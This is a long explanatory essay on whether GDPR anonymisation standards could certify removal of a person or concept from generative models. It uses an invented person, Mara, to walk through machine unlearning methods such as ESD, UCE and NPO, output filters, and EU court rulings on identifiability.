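# Can anonymisation standards certify that a person or concept has been removed from a generative model?

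## Two claims that something is gone

Anonymisation means changing data about people until nobody can reasonably work out whom it describes. Hospitals, statistics offices and companies do it so that they can share records without exposing the people in them. They also have a legal motive, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers only personal data. An organisation may therefore use a truly anonymised file much more freely.

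Generative models produce text or pictures after training on huge collections of examples, mostly copied from the web. Those examples include many private people, who were almost never asked for permission. Researchers have responded with methods for removing something from a trained model, such as a person's face or a painter's style. Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training data or knowledge. Concept removal changes a model so that it no longer produces a chosen person, style or subject, or retains knowledge of it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) counted 428 new papers on unlearning between January and early December 2024, more than in all earlier years combined.

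A hospital that releases an anonymised file and a developer that releases a cleaned model both tell the public that something is gone. Regulators and courts have long experience of judging the hospital's claim, but there is no agreed test for the developer's.

Mara, an invented example, is a private person who lives in the EU. The training data for one developer's image model includes 40 photographs of her, and the training data for its language model includes a dozen web pages that mention her. She is alone in 25 of the photographs, with relatives or friends in ten, and in the background of the other five. Nine of the captions include her name. The web pages include an old employer's staff list, some running results and a local news story about a planning dispute. She wants all of it removed from both models.

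### Personal, pseudonymous and anonymous data

The European Commission's *Definitions of “personal data” and “processing”* describes personal data as any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living individual. Names, home addresses and the advertising identifier of a phone all qualify. Pieces of information that identify nobody on their own can also qualify if someone could combine them to identify a particular person.

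A photograph of Mara is information about her even without a caption. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted in July 2026 for public consultation, lists a picture of a person among its examples of information about that person. The EDPB brings together the EU's national privacy regulators. In brief, the legal test for whether an uncaptioned picture also *identifies* Mara is whether somebody could tell her apart from other people by means reasonably likely to be used.

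Pseudonymous data falls between named data and anonymous data. Suppose Mara's running club gives its training logs to a sports scientist but first replaces each name with a code, so that Mara becomes R-0417, and keeps a table that matches codes to names. This fits the GDPR's definition, which the EU's railway agency reprints in ERA's *Pseudonymisation*. Under that definition, nobody can attribute the data to a particular person without additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. The EDPB's *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025) explains that this information may be a lookup table like the club's or a secret key. Whoever holds it can still link R-0417 to Mara.

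With anonymous data, there is no way to identify the person, or none that anyone is likely to use. The European Commission tells the public that anonymisation must be irreversible. The EDPB's 2026 draft is less strict, requiring that the likelihood of identification be insignificant in reality, but not necessarily zero.

In February 2025 the EDPB wrote that coded data remains personal even when another party holds the key. The Board's 2026 draft instead assesses the data separately for each organisation concerned, following the EU Court of Justice's later decision in *EDPS v SRB*. The same coded file can now be personal data for the running club, which has the table, and anonymous for the scientist, who has no realistic way to get it. Anonymity therefore depends on who holds the data, which makes it difficult to label a file anonymous once and for all.

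The GDPR is under revision, but its current definition of personal data may well survive. White reported in October 2026 that the member states want to keep it (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### What training leaves in a model

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, together with a program for combining them. The program converts a prompt into numbers, multiplies these by weights, and adds up the results. It repeats the multiplication and addition through many layers, and the last layer produces the next word or the colours of a picture.

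The weights start out random. During training, the developer's software feeds in an example and has the model make a guess. For a language model the guess is the next word of a web page. For the most common type of image model, the software adds random speckle to a photograph and the model estimates what the speckle was. The software measures the error and calculates, for every weight, how a small change in that weight would affect it. Then it adjusts them all:

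new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

One photograph of Mara thus changes a vast number of weights, each by a tiny amount. The next photograph, of a bridge or a dog, changes them again. After enough of these changes, Mara's photograph has influenced almost every weight, but no weight is specific to her.

The first versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image model from 2022, were also too small to store every training picture separately. Their picture-making network has about 860 million weights, and the developers drew on a collection of roughly two billion captioned pictures. That is less than half a weight per picture. Most of what training leaves behind must therefore be patterns that many pictures share, although Bogen and colleagues point out that models also memorise a portion of their training data almost exactly.

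In a database table, a clerk can search for Mara's name and delete her rows without changing any others, and anybody can repeat the search to check. Bogen and colleagues say bluntly that nothing comparable is possible with a model, since there is no way to cleanly find and delete one training example in the weights. Even if the developer had logged the exact adjustments that Mara's 40 photographs caused, subtracting them would not undo the photographs' full effect. Each slope in the formula depends on the weights at that moment, so her photographs also altered every later adjustment, and those indirect effects would remain.

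The developer *can* treat the training data as a table. It can delete Mara's files from the data and train a new model from scratch, but this is often prohibitively expensive. Cheaper methods alter the existing weights or only block certain outputs.

Even a new model might reveal facts about Mara. Bogen and colleagues separate observed information, which is explicitly in the training data, from latent information, which follows from patterns in it. For example, one text mentions that Carlos is going to a party at Susan's house on Thursday, and another that Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can then produce the statement that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though it appears in no text. The same could happen to Mara if one page names her employer and another, which never mentions her, gives the employer's town.

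### How a prompt steers a picture

An image model connects words to pictures through embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent pieces of text. A component called a text encoder splits the prompt into words and parts of words and computes an embedding for each, taking the neighbouring words into account. The first Stable Diffusion turns every prompt, however short, into 77 embeddings of 768 numbers each. Through training, phrases with similar meanings, such as "a woman running" and "a female jogger", get similar embeddings.

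The picture begins as random speckle, which the network removes gradually over perhaps a few dozen steps. Each step combines every region of the half-formed picture with the numbers from the prompt, so the embedding influences the result from the first rough shapes to the last details. If nine training captions contained Mara's name, the embedding of her name may move the picture towards her face, but nine captions may also be too few to have that effect.

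A developer who shows that the prompt "Mara" now produces a stranger has tested only that prompt. A description of her red jacket at a harbour race might still produce her face. If the model has open weights, meaning that anyone can download, inspect and retrain it, a determined person can skip words altogether and search for numerical inputs that produce it.

### What Mara is asking for

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers still dispute whether and how this right applies to a trained model. They consider deleting an entire model for one person an extreme reading of the law, because the model also contains traces of thousands of other people, or more.

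Developers also have little time to respond. The GDPR normally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, with a possible extension of two more, and California's privacy law allows 45 days, extendable to 90. That is plenty of time to delete a record from a database, but retraining a large model that quickly for one person is much harder, and thousands of people might ask. A developer could spread the cost by retraining for a batch of requests, but Mara would have to wait for the next batch.

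It is unclear which photographs Mara's request covers. The 25 that show her alone are easy, provided the developer can find them among billions of files that nobody sorted by person. Bogen and colleagues ask whether such a request should extend to family photographs and to pictures that show the person only in the background, and they find no technical answer. The EDPB's 2026 draft defines a "record" as everything in the data that is known to relate to one individual, including images, and one item can belong to several people's records. A photograph of Mara with her sister belongs to both of their records, and her sister may not object to its inclusion.

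Before anything can be removed from the language model, someone has to find out what it holds about Mara, and nobody knows that yet. Unlearning methods generally start from a list of things to forget. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) proposes a way to draw up such a list for one person, by comparing the probability that a model assigns to a true statement about them with the probability of false alternatives, across several wordings. If the model consistently assigns a higher probability to the person's true employer than to invented ones, it has probably stored the association. Staufer tested 200 people against 15 language models, ranging from 410 million to 70 billion weights, and found that memorisation increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. A model should therefore memorise much less about Mara, who appears on a dozen pages, than about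 a celebrity who appears on thousands. But a correlation across 200 people doesn't show what this model memorised about her, so the developer would have to test for her specifically.

### Who would rely on a certificate

Suppose the developer does something to both models and somebody issues a certificate, meaning a statement by a named party that the model passed a stated removal test, on stated assumptions. Mara has the most at stake and is probably the least able to check it. If the certificate is wrong, she stops looking and complaining while strangers can still generate her face. People she knows may be the greater worry. The EDPB lists partners, friends, colleagues and neighbours among those who might try to identify someone in supposedly anonymous data, because they often know things that outsiders do not. A former partner with his own photographs of her knows what to look for. Correcting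 the certificate also does nothing about copies of the weights that people have already downloaded.

The developer would use the certificate to close Mara's request and to defend itself later. Under the EDPB's draft, however, a label gives little protection if the facts contradict it. Once identification becomes more than insignificantly likely, formerly anonymous data counts as personal again, and whoever controls it is accountable for what they do with it. The Board also tells organisations to keep documentation of their tests and not to use words like "anonymous" or "de-identified" while people remain identifiable. Bogen and colleagues describe regulators seeking the deletion of entire models, a remedy known as algorithmic disgorgement. The developer can also lose if a test wrongly finds Mara in a model that no longer holds her, because it may then pay for unnecessary retraining.

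A regulator that accepts a bad certificate dismisses a justified complaint. Other developers will then copy the method and cite the decision, so the same hidden fault could spread to many models before anyone finds it.

A company might also build on the finished model, for example to make a tool for advertising pictures. It never collected Mara's photographs and does not have the training data, so it can't search the data for her or retrain the model without her. The certificate may be its only evidence that she has been removed. If the certificate is wrong, the company could be processing her data without knowing it, and may have to withdraw a product because of somebody else's error. Even a correct certificate might not be enough, because the company will probably train the model further, and the test covered only the model as it was before that training.

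### Could the older test serve for the newer claim?

Both are claims that something cannot be recovered, and both are hard to verify because failing to find Mara in a file or a model may mean either that she is not there or that the search was poor. The result also depends heavily on who is searching and what additional information they have. The EDPB's 2026 draft covers AI models as well. Under the draft, anonymity can fail, for example, when someone prompts a model with what they already know about a person and draws out something new.

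Anonymisation standards are far from a perfect fit for removal from a model. An assessor can read a file row by row but cannot read a model's weights that way. Anonymisation is often meant to keep the information and remove only its connection to a person. The sports scientist still wants the running times, whereas Mara wants the face itself gone. The GDPR protects living people, but developers also announce that they have removed a painter's style or a cartoon character.

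Still, people applying the anonymity test can draw on court rulings, technical criteria and a long history of failures, and nothing as long-established exists for the removal claim. It is still unclear whether that test, or some part of it, could be used to show Mara and the others who depend on the answer that she is gone from the model.

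## What "removed" can mean

A developer who tells Mara that she has been removed from its image model could mean any of three things. The first claim, *never used*, is that the model is now the same as if it had never been trained on her photographs. The second, *no longer holds*, is that the weights contain nothing from which anyone could reproduce her face. The third, *no longer shows*, is only that the model no longer shows her face to its users.

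A model can meet one of these meanings of "removed" without meeting the others. A developer can leave out all 40 of Mara's photographs and still end up with a model that draws her, if the training data includes others from her running club's website. It can also put a filter in front of a model that is still able to draw her face. Removal can also go too far. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, warn that over-forgetting an item may reveal that it was in the training data, which researchers call the Streisand effect. If the language model rates Mara's real employer as far less likely than any invented one, an observer could guess that someone had tried to remove it. Such a model won't name her employer, but it clearly differs from one trained without her pages.

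### As if the data had never been there

Training involves chance, so two runs on the same photographs produce different models. The formal version of *never used* therefore compares how likely each possible model is to result from cleaning and from retraining without the removed data, rather than requiring a cleaned model to match one particular retrained model weight for weight.

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, gave a definition of this kind for removing a single item, and Sekhari, Acharya and colleagues (2021), in *Remember What You Want to Forget*, gave a variant for removing several at once. The items to remove are the forget set, here Mara's 40 photographs. The retrained reference is a model that the developer trains again in the same way without them. A removal method meets (ε,δ)-unlearning if, for every set T of possible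 models,

Pr[cleaned model is in T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model is in T] + δ

and the same inequality holds with "cleaned" and "retrained" swapped.

T can be the set of models with any given property. Suppose it contains all models that draw Mara's face when someone types her name, and that 20% of retrained models would do so. With ε = 0.1, the factor e^ε is about 1.105, so the share among cleaned models must lie between roughly 18% and 22%. With ε = 1, it could be as high as 54%, a much weaker guarantee. The δ is a small extra allowance, which Guo and colleagues describe as an upper limit on the probability that the bound set by ε fails.

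If ε and δ are both zero, the two ranges of models are identical, which is called exact unlearning. Even exact unlearning only guarantees that cleaned models draw Mara as often as retrained ones do. If every retrained model drew her, a method could meet the definition exactly even though every cleaned model drew her too.

Exact unlearning is easy for some very simple models. Sekhari and colleagues use an average as their example. Suppose ten runners have a mean time of 50 minutes and Mara's time is 59. Subtracting her time from the total and dividing by nine gives 49 minutes, exactly what the mean would have been if she had never run. There is no equivalent subtraction for removing one person's data from a large neural network.

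Guo and colleagues explain that cleaned weights can be very close to the retrained ones and still reveal whose data was used. For example, a model might have one weight per club member, which training moves away from zero only if that member is in the data. If a removal method shrinks Mara's weight to 0.001, the result is very close to the retrained model, but anyone who reads that weight can tell that she was in the data. Guo and colleagues' method adds enough random noise to the training objective from the start to hide what a small leftover would reveal.

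They proved their guarantee for linear models, which are far simpler than image or language generators. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all methods with such proofs were developed for the older field of prediction and classification and do not carry over directly to generative models. Even where a proof exists, nonzero ε and δ allow some difference between the cleaned model and a retrained one. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, showed for image classifiers that the two models can satisfy the definition and still disagree about slightly altered versions of the removed pictures. It is a separate question whether an outsider could check the formal claim for a large model at all.

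### Holding and showing

The claim that a model *no longer holds* a person or concept has no comparable definition. Marino and colleagues point out that people often want to remove a fact or concept that is not explicitly represented in either the data or the generative model. Researchers therefore use provisional tests.

*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) tests erasure using the random noise from which an image model generates a picture. If a concept is really gone, no likely starting noise should lead the model to a good picture of it. Many erasure methods failed this test.

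Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, proposed a threshold for when a language model counts as having forgotten a passage. They give the model the beginning of the passage, let it continue, and count how many short runs of words match the real continuation, then average the results over every possible cutting point. They also measure how often the model's top guess for the next word is right. The passage counts as forgotten when both scores are no higher than the average for text that was not in the training data. This is a sensible test of whether the model can recite Mara's staff page, but it tests only one wording. A model that fails to recite the page could still name her employer when asked.

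*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) distinguishes two mechanisms of erasure. Some methods work by avoidance, redirecting the prompt's influence so that a request for a dog produces something else, although the model can still draw dogs. Others work by destruction, reducing the model's likelihood of producing the concept at all. Only destruction could make it true that the model *no longer holds* the concept, rather than just no longer showing it. Destruction also makes the concept harder to recover, but it may damage similar concepts.

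### Retraining

Full retraining without the forget set achieves exact unlearning by construction, and it is the only method here that fully supports the claim *never used*. However, the claim covers only the files the developer deleted. If the search for Mara missed the five photographs with her in the background, the retrained model is unaffected by the other 35 but was still trained on those five.

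Bogen and colleagues use the term structural removal for variants of full retraining that need less computation. The developer organises training from the outset so that a later deletion requires redoing only part of it. The guarantee is the same as for full retraining, but a developer cannot apply these methods to a model already trained in the ordinary way.

Retraining is weaker evidence for the other two claims. The developers of Stable Diffusion trained version 2.0 from scratch on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took 150,000 hours of processor time. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) ran 4,703 prompts from a benchmark of inappropriate requests. Version 1.4 produced 796 images with exposed body parts, and version 2.0 produced 417, about half as many. The filter may have missed many pictures, and the researchers caution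 that because retraining takes so much computation, it is hard to trace a change in a model to a change in its data.

### Fine-tuning an image model away from a name

The same researchers offered a much cheaper alternative called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs no photographs of Mara, only a text description such as her name, because it uses what the model already associates with those words. It works with two copies of the model, one frozen and one that changes:

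1. The changing copy starts a picture from the prompt "Mara" and stops partway, with speckle still in it.
2. The frozen copy estimates the speckle in that half-finished picture twice, once with the prompt "Mara" and once with no prompt. The difference between the two estimates is what her name contributes.
3. The software computes a target that points the opposite way: target = estimate without prompt − η × (estimate with "Mara" − estimate without prompt).
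4. It adjusts the changing copy so that its own estimate for "Mara" moves towards the target.

If the estimate for one spot in the picture is 0.50 without a prompt and 0.58 with her name, the target at η = 1 is 0.42. A larger η moves the target further below 0.50. The researchers repeated the cycle 1,000 times for each concept.

What gets removed depends largely on which weights the developer lets change. The words of a prompt influence the image through the cross-attention weights. When the researchers changed only those, Van Gogh's style disappeared if the prompt named him, and other painters' styles barely changed. When they changed the other weights instead, the effect no longer depended on his name, but images in the styles of many other artists also lost aspects of his style. In Mara's case, if only the cross-attention weights changed, a prompt describing her red jacket at the harbour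 race could still produce her image. Changing the other weights might alter the faces of women who look like her.

Private people pose a further difficulty. If nine captions were too few to tie Mara's name to her face, the two estimates in step 2 are nearly equal, so ESD has almost no difference to work with and would change the model very little. A test using her name would then succeed both before and after ESD was applied.

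"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" (2023), which introduced ESD, says the method removes concepts permanently, even against users who have the weights. Researchers have since recovered concepts that ESD had erased. The paper does not offer ESD as support for *never used*. It describes its problem as very different from unlearning particular training data, since nobody knows which of billions of pictures taught the model a style. ESD can support *no longer shows* for the kinds of prompt that have been tested, but *no longer holds* would need further evidence.

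### Rewriting the link between a word and a picture

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents Unified Concept Editing (UCE), a method that changes the cross-attention weights without any training. Cross-attention multiplies the embedding of each word in the prompt by two grids of weights. One product, the key, determines which regions of the picture the word affects, and the other, the value, determines what the word adds there.

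UCE replaces both grids. The developer lists what to erase, with a substitute for each item, and what to preserve. To erase Mara, the substitute might be "a woman". The new grid W should then give the embedding of "Mara" the output that the old grid gave "a woman", and leave the outputs for everything on the preservation list as they were. Formally, W minimises

Σ (erase) ‖W·c − W_old·c*‖² + Σ (preserve) ‖W·c − W_old·c‖²

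where c is the embedding of a listed item and c* that of its substitute. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line through points, so one matrix calculation gives the best W directly. The edit takes less than a minute.

The method damages image quality when it erases too many artists. The researchers erased growing numbers of artists from Stable Diffusion and measured image quality with a standard score on which lower is better. The score was 14.5 for the original model, 15.1 after 100 artists were erased, and 72.4 after 500. A developer with thousands of requests like Mara's could not simply keep adding names.

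UCE changes what the model generates from her name and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, including whatever weights shape a face once generation has begun. It supports the claim *no longer shows* for prompts that use her name or something close to it.

Newer image models have a different internal design, so researchers have had to adapt their removal methods. In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) replace the narrow layer between the text encoder and the picture-making network with a substitute trained to imitate it. The substitute breaks its input into separate features, and the developer switches off those belonging to the unwanted concept. On Flux, a model with 12 billion weights, this beat earlier methods at removing styles by up to 21 percentage points. Kumar and colleagues stress that the change is part of the model and cannot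 be detached. That makes it more durable than a filter, but it still acts on the path from words to picture, so its durability does not show that the picture-making network no longer holds the concept.

### Running training backwards

Jang and colleagues used gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on text that a language model should forget. Each adjustment adds the slope term instead of subtracting it, which makes the model a little worse at predicting Mara's staff page. This is meant to roughly undo the original training on that page. In their tests on models of up to 2.7 billion weights, gradient ascent made chosen passages hard to extract and did little or no harm to the larger models' general abilities.

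The process improves forgetting briefly, but if it continues for too long, the model's general ability drops to zero and its output becomes gibberish. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse in *Negative Preference Optimization*. It happens because the error has no upper limit, so every further step pushes just as hard even after the model gives the staff page almost no probability.

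Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), shrinks the gradient-ascent steps as the model forgets. Let r be the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average of (2/β) × log(1 + r^β), where β is a setting the developer chooses. Differentiating this shows that each step equals a gradient-ascent step multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). With β = 1, the multiplier is 1 at the start, about 0.18 when the passage is a tenth as likely as it was, and about 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely.

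Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Earlier methods struggled to forget even 10% of the authors, but versions of NPO with extra training on the material to be kept gave reasonable results at 50%.

NPO's stated aim is a model that behaves like the retrained reference, so it at least targets *never used*. TOFU also allows a direct comparison with that reference, because its dataset is small enough for researchers to retrain on. A good score is evidence that the two models behave similarly on the benchmark's questions, but it does not prove (ε,δ)-unlearning. For Mara's dozen pages in a commercial model, there would normally be no retrained reference to compare with.

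### Filtering what comes out

An output filter is a second program that inspects each finished picture or text and blocks what it recognises, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The first Stable Diffusion release included one that replaced explicit images with black ones, but users could easily switch it off because the code and weights were public. Prompt filters work similarly, but check the prompt before the model generates anything.

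A filter can support only the claim *no longer shows*, and only for a service that the developer runs itself. To block pictures of Mara, the filter must recognise her, so the developer may have to keep data about her face to honour a request to remove it.

### Why one kind of removal does not bring the other

Bogen and colleagues base their 2024 critique on the difference between removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs. They argue that neither guarantees the other, and Mara's case illustrates this in both directions.

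Suppose the developer finds every photograph and page about Mara and retrains both models without them. The language model could still reveal something sensitive about her, because it contains patterns from thousands of people who share her age, town and habits. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who types in public facts about a person and asks about that person's health, and a model that reveals something sensitive by combining those facts with what it learned about similar people.

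Their image example is CommonCanvas, a model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, so its training data includes no unlicensed, copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because people had shared their own photographs from places like Disney World. This applies only partly to Mara, because a private person doesn't appear in countless strangers' holiday photos. If the developer found all her pictures, the model would probably have little left to draw her from unless the user described her closely. It is more likely that the developer's search would miss some of her pictures.

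Suppose instead that the developer only adds a filter or uses UCE, so that people who type Mara's name get somebody else's face. That may be most of what she wanted if she objected to people generating pictures of her. It doesn't address an objection to the company using her photographs without asking, because those photographs still shape the weights.

Bogen and colleagues complain that researchers and policymakers treat removal and suppression as interchangeable. This complaint seems hard to dispute, because it needs only one example in each direction. They do not conclude that removal is always the better remedy. They compare suppression to a 2019 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice required Google to keep certain results out of searches on a person's name in the EU, without necessarily requiring deletion of the underlying data.

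### The replies

Most respondents accept the distinction but disagree about where the term "unlearning" belongs. Marino and colleagues would reserve it for methods that change a model's parameters and treat filters as a separate subject. This division is tidy, but it groups retraining, ESD and gradient ascent together, though they support different claims. Mara could learn from the word where the developer made a change, but not what the change achieved.

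*SoK* (2025), a survey of methods for language models, instead classifies them by intention. Removal-intended methods, typically gradient ascent, are meant to eliminate the data's traces from the weights, while suppression-intended methods are meant to keep the model from producing the data. The survey treats suppression as more pragmatic because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. It classifies gradient ascent as removal by intention, but Bogen and colleagues count further training without any guarantee about the data as suppression. Their stricter classification is safer for a certificate, because a developer's intention is not evidence about the finished model.

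The debate over terminology continued in 2026. *Position* (2026) holds that researchers overuse the term "machine unlearning" for language models, and *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls for using "unlearning" and "untraining" as separate terms. *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning* (2026) argues, against Marino and colleagues, that unlearning should focus on controlling outputs.

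A more practical reply is to certify the output claim directly. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) note that the guarantees of Guo and Sekhari cover the removal of data, not whether someone can still get a suppressed concept out of the model. They therefore aim to bound the probability that an edited model still draws the concept, without using a retrained model as a reference. Mara could in principle receive both kinds of certificate for the same model, and if one failed, that would not show the other to be false.

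## When a person counts as identifiable

Information is personal data if it relates to a person and somebody could tell that person apart from others. Otherwise, it is anonymous. To judge whether somebody could identify the person, an assessor considers who might do so and what means they would have.

Whether a person counts as identifiable depends largely on Recital 26 of the GDPR, one of the numbered explanations that precede the law's binding articles and that courts use to interpret them. Under Recital 26, the assessor must consider all the means that the controller or "another person" is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, directly or indirectly. (The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data.) What is reasonably likely depends on objective factors, including the cost and time of identification, the technology available at the time, and technological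 developments. Recital 26 does not specify whose means count when several parties each hold part of the necessary information. The EU Court of Justice has been deciding this case by case since 2016.

### Information that relates to a person

A photograph of Mara relates to her because of its content. The EDPB also recognises two less direct links, through purpose and effect. The value of a house relates to its owner through purpose when an official uses it to set the owner's tax. Location data from taxis relates to the drivers through effect because it can show when a driver takes a break, even if the company collected it only to plan routes. In its press release on *EDPS v SRB*, *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court of Justice explained that an opinion is always closely linked to the person who holds it, so nobody needs to examine its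 content, purpose or effect to establish the link.

The link need not be visible. In the EDPB's view, information can relate to someone even if it takes further processing to reveal this, and group statistics are the main example. If a known technique can recover facts about one person from totals about a group, then the totals may relate to that person. A model's weights are even harder to read than a table of totals, but by the same reasoning a developer can't dismiss them just because no single number is about Mara. It depends on whether a workable technique gets something about her out of them. (The Board dealt with AI models specifically in its Opinion 28/2024.)

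### Telling one person from another

The EDPB defines identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, so that it is possible to treat them differently. This does not require a name. The Board gives the example of a street on live CCTV, where many people wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one person in a black suit is walking a dog. Details of someone's belongings can also identify them. For example, a website can recognise a returning visitor by the combination of browser, operating system, screen resolution and time zone. An advertising company that tracks people this way has identified them, even if it never learns their names.

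The facts on Mara's web pages could work like the suit and the dog. Many people ran the same races, many worked for her old employer and several took part in the planning dispute, but probably only one person did all three. If the language model still connects those facts, its output can identify her without naming her. Anyone who knows her can recognise her face in a picture from the image model, and a stranger could submit the picture to a face-search website.

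UCE cuts the link between Mara's name and her face. This is therefore close to what the running club did when it replaced her name with R-0417, except that any photograph of her could serve as the key.

### Four court rulings

Patrick Breyer, a German politician, objected to federal government websites storing their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers that identify an internet connection. The government saw only the numbers, but internet providers knew which customer was using each one. In *Breyer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that the numbers could still be personal data for the government if it had a legal route to the providers' records, for example through the authorities after a cyberattack. The Court returned to this reasoning in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), explaining that the person remained identifiable even though others held the identifying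 information. The EDPB goes further and treats any access that the law provides as a means reasonably likely to be used. For a model, a comparable route might be a court order that lets a claimant inspect the training data.

*Gesamtverband Autoteile-Handel (Accès aux informations sur les vehicules)* (2023), which lawyers usually call *Scania*, added that giving data to someone else can change its status for the giver. A German association of parts wholesalers wanted the Swedish truck maker Scania to provide a list of its vehicles' identification numbers. Such a number describes a truck, and the German court that referred the case thought that it was generally not personal data. However, a vehicle's registration certificate shows the number together with the holder's name and address. According to the ruling, as quoted by the European Law Blog (2024), the number is personal data for independent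 operators if they may reasonably have the means to link it to a person. It is then also, "indirectly", personal data for the manufacturer that makes it available, even if the manufacturer could not make the link itself.

The next ruling, *Judgment of the Court (Sixth Chamber) of 7 March 2024*, is better known as *OC v Commission*. In 2020 the EU's anti-fraud office, OLAF, published a press release about a "promising young scientist" in Greece. It left out her name but mentioned a grant of about €1.1 million, the EU agency that paid it, her network of more than 40 researchers and that her father worked at the same university. A German journalist worked out who she was. The scientist sued, and the General Court, the EU's lower court, dismissed her claim after asking whether an average reader could have identified her without additional information.

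The Court of Justice set that judgment aside after examining whether the people for whom the press release was intended could reasonably identify her, particularly by combining its statements with information on the internet. The EDPB points out that press releases are meant for journalists, including investigative journalists with better research skills than most people, so the assessor has to consider what those journalists, at least, could do. In October 2025, the General Court ordered the European Commission to pay the scientist €50,000, according to FRA's *CJEU Case T-384/20 / Judgment* (2025).

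*EDPS v SRB* arose from the collapse of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. Each carried a random 33-digit code, and only the SRB could link the codes to names. Several participants complained that nobody had told them their comments would go to Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed and reprimanded the SRB.

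The Court of Justice found that the comments were still personal data for the SRB, which had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters some other way, for instance by cross-checking the comments against other information. The SRB still had a duty to inform people about recipients. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the Court judged it from the SRB's position at that moment.

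The same reasoning would apply to Mara's photographs if they were personal data for the developer when it collected them. Any duties the developer had to her at that time would remain even if its model later became anonymous for every user.

### One file, two answers

The EDPS had argued that coded data is personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The EDPB supported this, warning that a company could otherwise remove the law's protection from data by passing it to an outsider, who might then share it, publish it or send it abroad without restriction.

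The Court replied that the test of reasonable means would have no practical effect if coded data were always personal for everyone. It also noted that some duties, such as informing people, require knowing who they are, and that the law can't impose these on an organisation that has no way to find out. To address the concern about a loophole, it applied the rule from *Scania*. Suppose the sports scientist, for whom R-0417 is anonymous, passes the file to a colleague. If it "cannot be ruled out" that the colleague has reasonable means of identifying Mara, the file is personal data for that transfer and for whatever the colleague does with it.

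"Cannot be ruled out" is a strict standard that does not fit well with a test based on likelihood. The more natural reading is that the sender must be able to rule out recipients who have realistic means of identifying the person, but can ignore purely theoretical means. This is manageable when a file goes to one colleague, but much harder when it goes to the whole internet.

A company also can't make data anonymous by outsourcing its processing. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation that processes data on another party's behalf must judge whether someone is identifiable from that party's perspective. If the image developer rents computers from a cloud company to run its model, the cloud company can't call the model anonymous because its own staff don't know who Mara is. The company that builds an advertising tool on the finished model, however, makes its own decisions, so an assessor would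 judge the model from that company's position. The Board takes the same approach to a research institute that receives patient records without names and decides independently how to use them.

Assessing each holder separately takes a lot of work, and the assessor may miss something that one of them can do. The EDPB therefore also offers a simplified approach, which ignores differences in what holders can access. This approach tends to err by treating anonymous data as personal. It is not a stricter legal standard, so Mara could not prove that a developer broke the law just by showing that its model fails the simplified assessment. But it seems the better choice for a certificate that will accompany a model from one company to the next, because the assessor can't know who the later holders will be.

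### How small the likelihood must be

The Court has held that a means of identification does not count if the risk of identification appears in reality to be insignificant. This can be because the law prohibits identification or because identification is impossible in practice, for example because it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

If anonymity required zero risk of identification, hardly any useful data about people would qualify. The sports scientist might join Mara's running club, for example, and recognise her unusual training schedule. Some such coincidence is always possible, and a rule that counted them all would put most medical and statistical research back under the GDPR, although Recital 26 expressly excludes anonymous research data.

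Neither the Court nor the Board has put a number on "insignificant". For a generative model, the likelihood of identifying someone depends on how often a person tries, so calling it insignificant means little unless the amount of effort is specified. Suppose that a vague prompt produces a recognisable Mara once in every million pictures. Someone who enters it ten times will almost certainly not see her, but someone who uses software to generate a million pictures has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%, of getting at least one of her. If they already have a photograph of her, face-recognition software can pick out the match.

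The EDPB considers a dataset anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Otherwise, the holder has to treat the whole dataset as personal data, unless it handles the anonymous and personal parts separately. Nobody can divide a model's weights this way. If the rule for datasets carries over to models, removing Mara perfectly would settle her complaint, but the model would still be personal data if it had memorised one other person.

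### Who might try, and what would stop them

To decide which means are reasonably likely, the EDPB tells assessors to look at all objective factors, including:

- the data itself, and how aggregated, unique, accurate and precise it is
- the context of its release or use, including any effective and permanent restrictions on access
- the additional information that would allow identification, and how likely someone is to obtain it
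- the money and time that obtaining it would take
- the technology available now, and developments that are reasonably foreseeable.

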